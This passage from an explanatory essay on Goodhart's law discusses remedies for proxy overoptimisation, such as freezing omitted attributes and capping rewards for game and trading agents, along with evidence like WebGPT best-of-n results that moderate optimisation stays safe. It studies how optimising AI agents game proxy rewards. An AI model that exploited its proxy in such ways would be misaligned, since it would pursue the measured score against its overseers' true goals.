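Another remedy is to stop the optimiser from changing the omitted attributes. If they all stay at their original levels and the proxy values the counted attributes correctly, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in the true outcome. A worker who spends five hours on task 1 and one on task 2, with four hours idle, could move the idle hours to task 1 and raise the value from 1.61 to 2.20. But the worker couldn't reach the even split, because task 2 must stay at one hour.

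Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an optimiser can reach the best possible state if the proxy is updated regularly and the optimiser leaves unchanged any attributes the proxy omits. At each step, the proxy includes only the most and least sensitive attributes. The proof assumes that returns do not increase and costs do not fall as attributes rise. This method is difficult to apply in practice because somebody must identify and protect every attribute that matters, including those nobody has thought to measure.

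Capping the score is simpler and removes the heavy tail from the proxy. Kwa and colleagues note that developers of game-playing agents have limited each change in score to between −1 and 1, but warn against capping a trading agent's profits in the same way. The cap would leave rare, very large losses out of the proxy and remove the agent's incentive to avoid them.

### Why many proxies cause no disaster

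People optimise many proxies hard without terrible results. *Constructing Goodhart* quotes John Maxwell's objection to the theory that if a proxy is the goal plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, "you're still best off maximizing the heck out of that proxy". This agrees with the results for independent, light-tailed errors. Optimising a proxy does harm only when the errors are larger or related to the goal, or when there is a trade-off between what the proxy counts and what it omits.

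Often there is no trade-off between the proxy and the true outcome. *Constructing Goodhart* describes a nail factory judged on the number of nails it makes. Using that number to decide how many machines to run causes no problem if machines affect the factory's value only through the number of nails, but using it to choose the mould leads to tiny nails. Even then, a factory that starts with a mould for huge, useless nails benefits at first, because smaller nails are both more numerous and more useful. The conflict begins when the factory can no longer make more nails without making them less useful. According to the post, this is probably the usual situation in real organisations.

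Even when improving the proxy reduces the omitted part, the reduction may be too small to make the true outcome worse. Holstein fertility declined for decades, but the extra milk yield was worth several times the estimated cost of that decline. Holstein breeding therefore shows the shift away from the omitted attribute described in Theorem 1, but not the losses described in Theorem 2.

People may also stop optimising well before the true outcome starts to get worse. OpenAI reports that people significantly preferred WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, when it gave the best of four answers, and that the best of 64 beat the version trained with reinforcement learning. Choosing from 64 answers amounts to 3.2 nats of optimisation, about a third of the amount at which OpenAI typically saw the true objective begin to fall.
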